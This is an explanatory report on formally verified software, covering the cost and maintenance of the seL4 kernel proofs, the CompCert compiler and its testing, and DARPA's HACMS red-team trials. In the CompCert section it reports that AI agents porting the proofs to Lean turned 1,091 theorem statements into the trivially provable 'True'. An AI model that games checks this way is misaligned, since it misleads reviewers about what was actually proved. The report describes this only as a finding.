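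In 2010 Klein put the cost at $700 per line of code for the whole 25 person-years and just under $350 for the twelve spent on the kernel. The 2014 article gives $362 per line for 22.7 person-years. The $700 and $362 figures cover nearly the same amount of work, so the gap between them must come from the price of labour. With 8,700 lines, the $700 figure implies about $244,000 per person-year and the $362 figure about $139,000. At the lower rate, the kernel and its functional correctness proof cost a little over $3 million.

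The team often compares this with traditional certification. An industry rule of thumb puts the cost of certifying software at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, at $1,000 per line. (An earlier paper by the team said $10,000, which the 2014 article corrects as an "embarrassing typo".) *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) adds $78 per line for the security proofs and concludes that affordability is no longer a barrier. Members of the team wrote this white paper with General Dynamics, a defence contractor that was planning to sell products based on the kernel. Klein, however, conceded that the comparison is not entirely fair, because certification involves more than verification.

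A comparison with ordinary software is more useful, but published estimates range from two to five times the effort. A standard cost model estimates that conventional engineers would need four person-years for a kernel of this size. seL4 took 22.7, so Klein gives a factor of about five in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. The factor of two rests only on the team's own forecast that, with its tools already built, it could produce and verify a second kernel of the same kind in eight person-years. That forecast is plausible, since nine of the original person-years went into reusable tools.

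Three million dollars is a lot for an academic project but very little for a large technology company. If all critical programs were as small as seL4, cost would not be much of an argument against verifying them.

### What drives proof effort

Mark Staples, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues used the seL4 records to look for patterns in proof effort. Klein summarises their three studies.

In the first study, the researchers counted the lines of specification and the lines of C code for each function that the kernel offers to programs. The two counts were linearly related, with a correlation of 0.95 for the executable specification and 0.92 for the abstract one. Function points, an industry measure of software size based on what users need, hardly correlated with code size (0.19).

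The second study also found a linear relationship, this time between the length of proofs and the time people spent on them. Length accounted for 91% of the variation in effort across the project's main proofs and specifications (R² = 0.914), and for 93% across 24 individual contributions. However, the number of lines per week differed considerably between the two sets of data.

The third study, by Matichuk and colleagues, compared the size of a theorem's statement, measured by the number of distinct definitions it depends on, with the number of lines needed to prove it. Proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement that depends on twice as many definitions tends to need a proof four times as long. The fit was very good in the largest set of seL4 invariants (R² = 0.937). The same quadratic relationship appeared in three other parts of the seL4 proof and in two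 unrelated projects, though with widely different coefficients.

This law is weaker than the fit suggests, because in most cases the correlation is much weaker unless the researchers first discard definitions that appear in the statement but aren't used in the proof. Strictly, nobody can know which definitions those are until the proof exists. The researchers reasonably reply that an experienced engineer could guess, but they did not test this. When Jasmin Blanchette and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, they found it in only about 50 of 200 entries. The entries that showed it were mostly about software, so the pattern may well hold for program proofs but not for mathematics in general.

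Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's designers, states a rougher version of the law in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a 2016 post on his blog, microkerneldude. He writes that experience shows effort growing roughly with the square of code size. seL4's refinement proofs took 11 person-years. For a kernel a thousand times as long, at 8.7 million lines, the proof would take 11 million person-years and cost about $1.5 trillion if effort grows with the square of size, compared with 11,000 person-years and about $1.5 billion if it grows in proportion to size.

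The second figure could be far too high. Matichuk and colleagues observed their curve across individual theorems, and nobody has measured it across whole systems of different sizes. Klein says that the three studies measured different things and do not yet provide a way to predict effort. The square law is also most plausible for code in which every part can affect every other part, as in seL4, where every kernel call must preserve each new invariant. If engineers could divide a large system into a thousand parts with clean boundaries, the total effort would be closer to the proportional figure. Heiser reports that proving two operations of a more modular file system, written in a language designed for verification, took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, against 1.4 for seL4. He warns against reading much into this because the samples were only 200 and 300 lines long. The railway software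 developed with the B method needed even less manual proof.

For an existing kernel, the estimate could also be too low, because seL4's designers avoided multiple processors, most interrupts and awkward parts of C, while the designers of large commercial kernels avoided none of these. The nearest thing to a test is the attempt to verify Microsoft's hypervisor. According to Klein and colleagues, the researchers eventually gave up and demonstrated their techniques on a small, idealised substitute. Klein concluded in 2010 that proving full functional correctness for millions of lines of code appeared infeasible "at this stage". All these estimates assume that people write the proofs. Researchers have since begun to test language models on theorems from seL4, and cheap machine labour would make each line of proof cheaper but would not reduce the number of lines.

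Klein also proposed avoiding the problem by building large systems so that most of the code does not need a proof. His example is a box that connects a user's terminal to one of two secret networks at a time and must never let information pass between them. The traffic goes through copies of Linux, each about a million lines long and treated as hostile. When the user switches networks, a small manager program destroys the current copy, wipes the network cards and starts a new copy that has access only to the other network. Only the kernel and the 2,000-line manager need to be correct. In 2010 Klein had built this system but had not yet proved all the links between his security model and the code. The method works because the kernel can enforce the property by keeping programs apart, but it does not assure that Linux will deliver the right data to the right address.

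### Keeping the proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program, and people kept changing seL4. The project's computers recheck all the proofs after each change and point out the ones that no longer hold. Klein and colleagues describe what the repairs cost:

| Change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, one day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| New call combining existing ones, one day to write | Under a quarter of a person-month |
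| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A new kind of capability, under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

For most changes, repairing the proof was much easier than writing it, contrary to what De Millo and colleagues expected. But the last row partly supports their view, since a change to less than a twentieth of the code took 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel created the new capabilities on the fly and deleted them after one use, which was unusual and broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to verify it. However, the team saves the work of fixing bugs in verified code, which is a large part of maintenance for most software.

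The proofs have grown much faster than the kernel. They reached 480,000 lines by 2014 and 600,000 by 2017, when the kernel was still about 10,000 lines long. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) puts them at more than a million lines. That is about 100 lines of proof for each line of kernel, although the proofs now cover several security properties and types of processor.

Each new processor needs its own proofs, because the kernel handles memory and interrupts differently on each. The most complete proofs are for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V chips, where they extend from the security properties down to the machine code. Gerwin Klein announced a functional correctness proof for the 64-bit x86 processors found in most PCs, but it left out the security properties, the machine code and Intel's hardware support for virtual machines. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*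 likewise lists only functional correctness for x86. For 64-bit Arm, the type of processor in most phones, Proofcraft announced functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026.

seL4 may be verified for some settings of a processor but not others. In 2024 the seL4 project counted 18 verified configurations out of 32, and aimed to raise the share to at least 90%. seL4's *Verified Configurations* says the gap exists because verification still takes longer than writing software. Andronick warns users that downloading seL4 does not necessarily give them a verified kernel.

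The longest delay was in verifying support for mixed-criticality systems, in which vital tasks share a processor with less important ones. A car might run its brakes and its entertainment system on one chip, and the kernel must ensure that the entertainment system never uses up time the brakes need. In 2017, Klein listed real-time scheduling for such systems among seL4's recent additions. Proofcraft finished its functional correctness proof on RISC-V some nine years later, in June 2026, and is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm. Proofcraft calls the scheduling support the largest new feature in seL4.

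Difficulty explains only part of such delays. Proofcraft's *seL4 verification roadmap* lists several proofs as awaiting funding and says that funding helps determine the order of work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the confidentiality proof on 64-bit Arm, and the US defence research agency DARPA is supporting the next stage of the mixed-criticality work. The delay matters more than the original cost to a group that wants to rely on verified software, because the group has to choose between new features and proved ones.

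### What remains assumed, and where people use it

The functional correctness proof assumes that several parts of the kernel are correct, including the assembly code, the start-up code, and the instructions that manage the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations. People have reviewed these parts thoroughly by hand. Klein and colleagues point out that all of them could in principle be verified, and that other researchers have verified similar code. The team chose to spend its limited resources on other work.

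The proof also assumes that the hardware model is correct, but the model was wrong for one of the team's own development boards, which frequently delivered interrupts that the kernel had switched off. Such interrupts were impossible under the model, which meant that the code that handled them was useless and should have been deleted. Engineers can add a fault like this to the model once they know about it.

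The security proofs also assume that permissions are set up correctly and that devices cannot write to memory without going through the processor. They do not cover timing leaks, although Sison (2026) describes work to include them. Verification of the kernel on multiple processor cores is also unfinished. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a setup where each core runs its own copy of seL4.

By 2017, according to Klein, people were using seL4 in space, in autonomous aircraft and in internet-connected devices. Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter running seL4 in DARPA's HACMS program. The figure of billions of devices in articles about the project refers to earlier kernels from the same family, which the proofs do not cover. seL4's known users mostly build specialised equipment in which a failure would be very expensive, and they can run conventional software beside the critical parts without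 verifying it.

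## The CompCert compiler: proving a translation correct

The seL4 team's 2009 proof covered the kernel's C code but not its compilation, so a compiler bug could still have produced a kernel without the proved properties. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that rules out such bugs in most of its stages. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at INRIA, France's public research institute for computing, started it in about 2004. A company now sells it, and researchers are still extending it.

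### How a compiler can undo a proof

An optimising compiler merges, moves and deletes instructions to make a program faster. Each change is safe only under certain conditions, and a compiler that gets a condition wrong may crash or, much worse, produce a faulty program without warning. Turning the optimiser off does not always prevent such errors. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that the version of GCC supplied with one release of Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned "true" at every optimisation level.

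*Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) explains that such bugs matter less for software checked only by testing, because testers run the compiled program and may catch the compiler's errors along with the programmer's. Proofs usually concern the source code, so they cannot reveal errors the compiler introduces later. Some makers of safety-critical software responded by turning off all optimisations and having people read the assembly code, which was expensive and made the programs slow.

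### The theorem

Let S be a source program and C its compiled version. An observable behaviour B records the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it does something to which the C language gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. S is safe if it can never go wrong, and S ⇓ B means that S can behave as B. The theorem, called semantic preservation, is then:

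```
if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe,
then for every B:  C ⇓ B  implies  S ⇓ B
```

If compilation succeeds and the source program S has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program C can do only what S could have done. This is refinement, with S as the abstract version. Any property of observable behaviour proved for S therefore holds for C. Compilation also preserves flaws. Hoare's division routine runs forever when y is 0, so its compiled version must do the same.

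Even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, and Leroy leaves usefulness to ordinary testing. The theorem also doesn't cover unsafe programs. *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2023), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a program that prints the third element of a two-element array. The compiled code typically prints some arbitrary number, which the theorem permits.

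The implication holds in only one direction because C leaves some choices open. In another of Blazy's examples, x starts at 0, f() adds 1 to x and returns the new value, and g() subtracts 1 from x and returns the new value. The expression f() + g() equals 1 if f runs first and −1 if g does. The C standard allows both orders and the compiler picks one, so the compiled program has fewer behaviours than its source.

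### One fragment, several passes

In 2009 the verified part of CompCert consisted of 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. The team gave each language a formal semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what its programs do, and proved each pass separately. If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole sequence. Here is how a small function fares, in simplified form:

```
int f(int a, int b) {
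    int k = 8;
    int s = a * b;
    int t = s + k;
    return t * b;
}
```

With a = 3 and b = 5, s is 15, t is 23 and the result is 115.

The early passes remove the peculiarities of C. For example, C uses the same plus sign for whole numbers, floating-point numbers and pointers, and one pass replaces it with a separate operator for each. A later pass breaks the function into single steps on temporaries, which are named values in unlimited supply:

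```
k := 8
s := a * b
t := s + k
u := t * b
return u
```

Constant propagation then works out that k is always 8 and changes the third line to t := s + 8.

Next comes register allocation. A processor has only a few registers, so the compiler has to decide which temporaries can share one. A temporary is live at some point in the program if a later step may still read its current value. Nothing reads k any more, so the compiler deletes the first line. The value of b is live until the last multiplication, alongside a, then s, then t, so none of these can share a register with b. But a, s, t and u are never live at the same time and can all use R1:

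```
R1 := R1 * R2
R1 := R1 + 8
R1 := R1 * R2
return R1
```

To prove this pass correct, the team needed a relation between the states of the two programs. Leroy's relation requires each live temporary to have the same value as its assigned register. It can't require this of every temporary, because after the first multiplication R1 contains 15, while a, also assigned to R1, is 3. The relation excludes a at that point because a is dead. The team showed that each step of the old program corresponds to one step of the new one and preserves the relation.

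Leroy's team worked from source to compiled code, the opposite direction from the seL4 team, because that proof is much easier. On its own, it would show that the compiled program can behave as the source does, but would not rule out other behaviours. But the assembly language is deterministic, so a compiled program has only one behaviour for given inputs, and that behaviour must be the source's.

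Blazy points out that this method could wrongly accept a compiler that deletes an endless empty loop. Each pass through the loop could count as matching zero steps of the compiled code, so the relation would stay true forever even though the source program never stops and the compiled one does. To prevent this, the proof must define a non-negative whole number that falls every time a source step has no counterpart. The number cannot fall forever, so the compiled program must eventually take a step.

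### Proving the algorithm or checking its answer

For constant propagation, the team wrote the algorithm in Rocq and proved it correct for every program. Register allocation is harder to prove correct. It is a graph-colouring problem in which the dots are temporaries, the colours are registers, and a line joins any two temporaries that must not share a register. Good methods for finding a colouring with few colours are complicated, but a finished colouring is easy to check by confirming that each line joins two different colours.

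Leroy therefore used a well-known colouring method in ordinary, unverified code, and had a small checker inspect each result. The checker confirms that no two interfering temporaries share a location, that no temporary occupies a register it conflicts with, and that whole numbers and floating-point numbers go to registers of the right kind. If a test fails, compilation stops. The team proved the checker, and the general form of such a proof is:

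```
if Validate(S, C) = true,
then C preserves the behaviour of S
```

Suppose a faulty allocator puts s in R2, which already holds b. The first multiplication would overwrite 5 with 15, and the function would return 23 × 15 = 345. The checker would reject this assignment because s and b interfere. Nobody has to trust the source of the assignment, which could be a buggy program, a random guess or an AI model. Proposals for gatekeepers that check an AI's proofs rely on the same fact.

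This method does not stop a bad allocator from making the compiler fail or produce slow code. Whether two programs behave alike is also undecidable in general, so any checker must sometimes reject correct translations. A small gap remains where verified and unverified code meet. Proofs in Rocq rely on a function returning the same output whenever it is given the same input, which unverified code need not do. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, think it very unlikely that this gap could lead to wrong code, but note that nobody has ruled it out.

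### Cost, speed and use

The published figures come from two very different stages of the project. The later ones are from *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of a port of CompCert to Lean.

| | 2009 | 2026 (version 3.17) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Rocq | 42,000 | 149,038 in the part ported |
| Effort | About 3 person-years | Several dozen person-years (estimate) |
| Running time of compiled programs | 12% longer than with GCC 4.0.1 | About 26% longer than with GCC 15.2 |

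The later line count includes a library for floating-point arithmetic. Both speed comparisons use GCC's second optimisation level, but with different test programs and processors.

In 2009, 14% of CompCert's 42,000 lines defined the compiler's algorithms, 10% defined the languages and 76% were proof. That is about 5.4 lines of proof per line of compiler, compared with at least 23 for seL4. Part of the difference arises because the CompCert team wrote the compiler in Rocq, the same language as its proofs, and could reason about it directly, whereas the seL4 team had to connect its proofs to C code.

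A compiler's structure probably helped as well. Each pass took 1,500 to 3,000 lines to specify and prove, and depended little on the others beyond the languages they shared. CompCert is therefore some evidence that proof effort need not grow with the square of a system's size if engineers can divide the system into largely independent parts.

Programs compiled with CompCert lag further behind GCC's than the early results suggested. In 2009, they ran more than twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code and only 7% slower than code compiled at GCC's first optimisation level. By 2026, GCC's programs took about 80% as long as CompCert's on 29 small tests and less than half as long on a particle-transport simulation, though there was almost no difference for the SQLite database. CompCert's developers must prove that each optimisation is correct, while GCC's can add one when it seems to work.

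AbsInt, a German company, sells CompCert under licence from INRIA. Blazy lists its commercial uses as emergency power generators and navigation algorithms in flight control. Framatome, a French maker of nuclear reactors, uses it to compile software that shuts reactors down safely. Engineers draw a diagram, one program turns the diagram into C, and a second, independently written program checks that the C matches the diagram. CompCert compiles the C only after this check.

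Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, found that Framatome's code constantly copies small data structures, and that CompCert compiles these copies into slow code. CompCert leaves each copy unexpanded until the end of compilation, then expands it with unverified code. To speed up the copying, they wrote an untrusted routine that merges neighbouring copies, adapted a verified checker to inspect its results, and moved the expansion into a pass with a proof. These changes also reduced the amount of code that people have to trust.

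### The Csmith experiment

The best evidence about whether the proof made a practical difference comes from a University of Utah group that was looking for bugs in compilers generally. Over three years, Yang and colleagues used a program called Csmith to generate random C programs that each printed a checksum of their variables at the end. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, usually one that disagreed with the majority.

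Csmith's tests work only if each test program has a single correct result. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which f and g run in f() + g(). Csmith had to avoid these behaviours or make sure that they could not affect the result, and most of its 40,000 lines of code served that purpose.

The group reported bugs to 11 development teams. Five made open-source compilers (GCC, LLVM, CIL, TCC and Open64), five made commercial ones, and the last was CompCert's. It found more than 325 bugs, and every compiler both crashed and silently produced wrong code at least once. For the two compilers that it tested most, the bugs lay in these parts:

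| | Front end (reads C) | Middle end (optimises) | Back end (writes assembly) | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 0 | 49 | 17 | 13 | 79 |
| LLVM | 10 | 75 | 74 | 43 | 202 |

In CompCert, the group found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end. One version treated a signed comparison as unsigned, so it evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as false. Two more bugs produced an instruction with a number too large for its field. The formal model of PowerPC assembly left out the size limit, so the proof could not catch the error, but the assembler (the program that turns assembly code into machine code) did. The group also found a handful of crashes. Leroy responded to the bugs by extending the verified part to cover some of the conversions that had gone wrong.

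The group found no errors in CompCert's middle end, where it found the most bugs in GCC and LLVM. By early 2011 it had tested the development version for about six CPU-years without finding any miscompiled code. The most common cause of the bugs in other compilers was a faulty test of whether an optimisation was safe, and a programmer can't complete the proof unless that test is right.

The bug totals are a poor basis for ranking the compilers, because the group concentrated on GCC and LLVM, whose developers fixed bugs quickly, and dropped each commercial compiler after finding a few. CompCert also performed fewer optimisations, so it had fewer chances to go wrong, and Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers. The location of the bugs is much stronger evidence, because every silent error in CompCert occurred in parts that the proof didn't cover.

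Regehr, a member of the group, later ran another two million random programs through versions 2.0 and 2.1, half of them with a newly added optimisation that replaces function calls with the code of the function being called. He found no wrong code. He also compiled the programs with GCC and Clang (LLVM's C compiler) with optimisation off, and found one error, in GCC. He concluded that the case for CompCert is that it produces faster code than GCC and Clang at settings that make them about as reliable. Leroy replied that Csmith had exposed several cases in which the new version stopped with an internal error, which the theorem allows.

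### Later defects and extensions

Researchers who extended the theorem to programs split across several files later found two faults in version 2.4. The first made a program print 2 instead of 0 when its two files were compiled separately, which the original theorem did not cover. The second came from a false axiom, a statement that the proof assumed without proving. If a program defined a function with the same name as one of CompCert's internal helpers, a simple conversion could return 3 instead of 5. Leroy's team fixed both faults, and the theorem has covered separate compilation since version 2.7.

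CompCert's formal models of processors have also contained mistakes. The release notes for AbsInt's *CompCert 3.5* (2019) describe errors in the models of PowerPC and x86 chips. The compiled code was correct, but the team had proved it correct "against the wrong specification".

Monniaux and Boulmé describe an error in CompCert's model of three types of processor. Some operations use a register as scratch space and destroy its contents, but the model omitted some of these registers. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in them, but a developer could have added an optimisation that stored needed values there, proved it correct against the model, and shipped a compiler that produced wrong code.

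The unverified code that writes out the final assembly has caused errors. A mistake in the routine for copying memory produced wrong code on four types of processor without warning. CompCert also printed the arguments of a rarely used arithmetic instruction in the wrong order. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*, released in February 2026, still had front-end bugs to fix, and its notes mention errors in translating switch statements and in calculations done during compilation.

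Over the same years, the developers extended CompCert from a large subset of C to almost all of the 2011 standard, and added support for ARM, RISC-V and x86 to the original PowerPC. Other researchers added defences against buffer overflows, one of which places a marker value on the stack to reveal tampering. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) reports that this defence was trivial to program but took real work to prove correct.

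The largest recent change is the Lean port by Wang and colleagues. In August and September 2026, one expert directed many AI agents that translated the verified core in about six weeks and completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction.

The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first. Everything compiled, but the first review found that 1,091 statements had become "True", which is trivial to prove and has no connection to the compiler. A proof checker cannot check whether the statements are the right ones to prove. Reviewing and repairing definitions and statements took 59% of the recorded AI usage, compared with about 27% for the main round of proving, though Wang and colleagues think in hindsight that they could have stopped reviewing earlier.

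The theorem could then be used to check further AI work. In 24 hours of running time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added three optimisation passes, with proofs, to the Lean version. The programs it compiled then ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled by the original CompCert, though compilation took about twice as long. No human had to judge whether the new passes were safe, because the final theorem had not changed and Lean had checked its proof.

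### A specification that already existed

As Blazy notes, a compiler is a complicated program with a simple specification, since its output must do what the source program means. A standards committee had already defined what C programs mean, and chip makers had documented what their instructions do, both for reasons unrelated to CompCert. The seL4 team, by contrast, had to write its own specification and then prove that it described a secure kernel.

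CompCert's developers still had to turn the English prose of the official language standards into mathematics. In an interview with ETAPS, a European software conference, Blazy called defining C realistically one of the first challenges. In 2009 the definition of the C subset took 1,100 lines. The intermediate languages took 300 to 600 lines each, but a mistake in one cannot invalidate the final theorem, which mentions only C and assembly. Leroy thought the agreement between the formal definitions and the official standards was perhaps the most delicate thing left to trust.

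Two teams may formalise the same public standard differently. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser of seL4, who argued that compiling the kernel with CompCert would not complete the chain of proof, because the two projects use different logics and nobody could be certain that they made the same assumptions about C.

A shared specification, the C standard, also made it possible to test CompCert against other compilers with Csmith. Leroy used the results to check his formal definition of C as well as his code. A project that invents its own specification has no independent implementations to test against.

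## DARPA's HACMS program: verified software under attack

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) from August 2012 to the spring of 2017. It paid professional attackers to try to break into vehicles that ran seL4 and other software built with formal methods, which was a harder test than the random programs Csmith used on CompCert. Most of the software on the vehicles had no proof of functional correctness, so the program mainly tested whether a small verified core can protect a much larger system.

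### Aim, teams and vehicles

In 2011, the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that they could replace all of a car's software without touching the car. One of their four methods was a song that played normally on a PC but caused a buffer overflow in the car's CD player. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who all managed HACMS, use this attack to illustrate the threat in *The HACMS program* (2017). They write that HACMS started from the premise that formal methods could remove many of the bugs that hackers exploit. The program focused on remote attacks, because one attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once, and assumed that the hardware was correct.

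An Air Team worked on aircraft and a Ground Team on land vehicles. The Air Team consisted of the avionics company Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the group behind seL4. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* puts the Air Team's budget at 18 million dollars over four and a half years, nearly six times the cost of the seL4 kernel and its functional correctness proof.

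Researchers developed their methods on an open vehicle, and specialists then applied them to a restricted one. The Air Team's open vehicle was a hobbyist's quadcopter, and its restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. The ground vehicles included small robots, an American-built car and a self-driving military truck. At the end of each 18-month phase, the teams handed their vehicles to a red team from Draper Laboratory, Oxford University and the security company Assured Information Security.

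### How the Air Team rebuilt the aircraft

Each aircraft ended up with a flight computer, which keeps it stable, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), the helicopter's original mission software was a single application of 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. It had no internal barriers to stop an attacker who broke into one part from reaching the rest.

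The team first wrote a model of the architecture, which lists the components and their connections. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A tool called AGREE then checks that the components' contracts together imply the contract for the whole system. Suppose the decryption component guarantees that it passes on only authenticated commands, and the internal network driver guarantees that it forwards only what it receives. If the driver has no other source of messages, the flight computer receives only authenticated commands.

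AGREE assumes that the smallest components satisfy their contracts. The team had to establish this by other means, and Cofer and colleagues include thorough testing among them. A proof about the whole system can therefore depend on tests of its components.

The argument also fails if some other component can send messages to the network driver. seL4 prevents this on the mission computer because a component can send a message only if it holds the right capability. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up reliably by hand. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool, CAmkES, that generates the configuration from a description of the components and their connections, along with a proof that the configuration allows only those connections.

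Galois then designed Ivory, a programming language that compiles to ordinary C, for the critical components. Ivory prevents memory errors by leaving out the features of C that cause most of them, such as pointer arithmetic, but it does not ensure that a program computes the right answer. Another tool generated the code connecting the components and the complete system image from the architecture model.

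Boeing's engineers converted the helicopter in stages. They first ran the old mission software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, which did not improve security by itself. They then divided the software among several virtual machines with limited communication between them, and rewrote the parts that handled communication, encryption and mission management to run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine. The program's managers compared the conversion to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes.

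### What the proofs covered

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods". This does not mean that anyone proved 80,000 lines functionally correct. The reasons for trusting each part of the two aircraft varied widely:

| Part | Reason for trusting it |
|---|---|
| seL4 on the mission computers | Proofs of functional correctness and isolation |
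| Communication and mission management | Memory safety, from Ivory |
| Helicopter's geofence and its check for being on the ground | Proof of functional correctness |
| Network component | Careful programming in C, with encrypted traffic |
| Camera software and Linux | None (isolated by seL4) |
| Operating system of the helicopter's flight computer | Commercial product, reachable only through the mission computer |
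| Tool that built the system image | Mostly unverified |
| Hardware and cryptography | Assumption |

A geofence is a monitor that overrides other software to keep an aircraft inside a set area.

The Air Team proved that the quadcopter's software as a whole is memory-safe, discards malformed or unauthenticated messages, and eventually delivers every valid message it receives to the motor controller. An attacker can still jam the radio so that no message arrives.

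The proofs were not combined into a single theorem about the aircraft. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that they were linked to the overall security argument only informally. The proofs about generated communication code covered only one of the three ways components communicate. The proof about the program that sets up the capabilities covered a model of that program but not its code.

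The Air Team used flight tests rather than proofs to show that the aircraft still flew properly, and it proved nothing about whether a mission was wise. "Secure" meant that the aircraft accepted orders only from authorised users. The requirements assumed that those users may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, because the designers did not want to limit what a legitimate military user could do.

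Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017) describes a proof that a ground robot will not drive into an obstacle, given a mathematical model of how it moves. Software on the robot checks whether its behaviour fits the model and switches to a fail-safe mode if not. The robot also compares its GPS position with the distance its wheels have turned, and a large disagreement suggests that someone is faking the GPS signal. In a live demonstration, the robot stopped safely in front of an obstacle. The comparison between sensors is a statistical test, so it can miss a fake signal if the disagreement is small enough to pass for ordinary measurement error.

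### The attacks

Fisher and colleagues describe most of the tests, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the flight:

| Test | Vehicles | Attackers' access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work, 2013 | All | Six weeks, with documents and source code | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle |
| End of phase 1 | Quadcopter | The same, attacking by radio | No break-in |
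| End of phase 2 | Quadcopter and helicopter | The same, then full control of the Linux partition | Camera software destroyed, flight unaffected |
| Flight, February 2017 | Helicopter | Malicious camera software and an infected USB device on board | Some subsystems compromised, flight unaffected |

In the first test, the red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the aircraft. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident their helicopter was immune to such attacks. The red team compromised it within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory faults in components from other suppliers, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

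seL4 did not contribute to the phase 1 result, because the quadcopter did not yet run it. Phase 2 was the hardest test of the kernel's proofs. The attackers had administrator rights in the Linux partition, so they could run any program alongside the flight-critical software. They launched a full attack while the quadcopter was in the air and still could not break out of the partition or disturb the flight.

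Boeing flew the helicopter near Mesa, Arizona, while its software was under attack. A virus on the USB device tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. The malicious camera software tried to reroute the aircraft into airspace that was off limits for the test. Cofer and colleagues report that the upgraded software defeated both attacks. DARPA says two test pilots were on board, while *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who never touched the controls.

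The six-week tests are better evidence than the flight, because the attackers could search for anything that worked, whereas the flight demonstrated two particular attacks. A safety pilot could also override the autonomous system during the flight, although DARPA emphasizes its willingness to risk the pilots' lives.

### What the red team still found

Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), the red team's final report, contains both more praise and more criticism than the short accounts suggest. The red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. The team thought the vehicles resisted most attacks to a degree rarely seen even in hardened systems in service. It also found many vulnerabilities during the program that the developers then removed, and some that remained at the end.

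Some of the remaining faults were in specifications. One aircraft violated its geofence, and the red team found that it could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its braking model was poor. Draper Laboratory says the specification in such cases did not match the property people intuitively wanted.

A vehicle whose controller has been proved correct can still crash if the proof assumes stronger brakes than the vehicle has. A vehicle moving at speed v that slows at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 10 metres per second, with an assumed rate of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres. If the brakes achieve only half that rate, perhaps because the ground is wet, it needs 20 metres. If the controller starts braking 10 metres from an obstacle, as proved, the vehicle will hit it. A monitor that compares the vehicle with the model might detect the weak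 brakes only after braking has begun.

Communications were a larger problem. Early in the program, DARPA had ruled much of communications security out of scope. The red team found that nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles had a critical counterpart in the final versions. It also found that an early version of the quadcopter's software was vulnerable to a replay attack, in which someone records a valid message and sends it again later. Checking the message's authenticity alone would not stop this attack, because the message is genuine. The red team found the attack by hand while preparing a formal model, then showed that its formal tools could find it too.

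Draper Laboratory reports that non-experts who used the developers' tools could not always tell which uses the proofs covered, and so believed they had guarantees they did not have.

Cofer and colleagues leave much of this out of the Air Team's account. They quote the red team's praise but stop just before the passage about remaining weaknesses, and they state that the assessments found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, likewise writes that after the first test the red team never managed to disrupt a rebuilt vehicle. These statements may be defensible if they exclude everything DARPA ruled out of scope, but readers would not learn from them that an aircraft had left its permitted area.

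### From "not hacked" to "unhackable"

Others drew stronger conclusions. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins as saying the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* argues that proving software does what it should, and nothing else, "implies someone cannot hack it".

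The attackers had all the source code and attended design meetings, so secrecy did not protect the vehicles. The same team had taken over the original helicopter within an hour, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the team's failure over six weeks.

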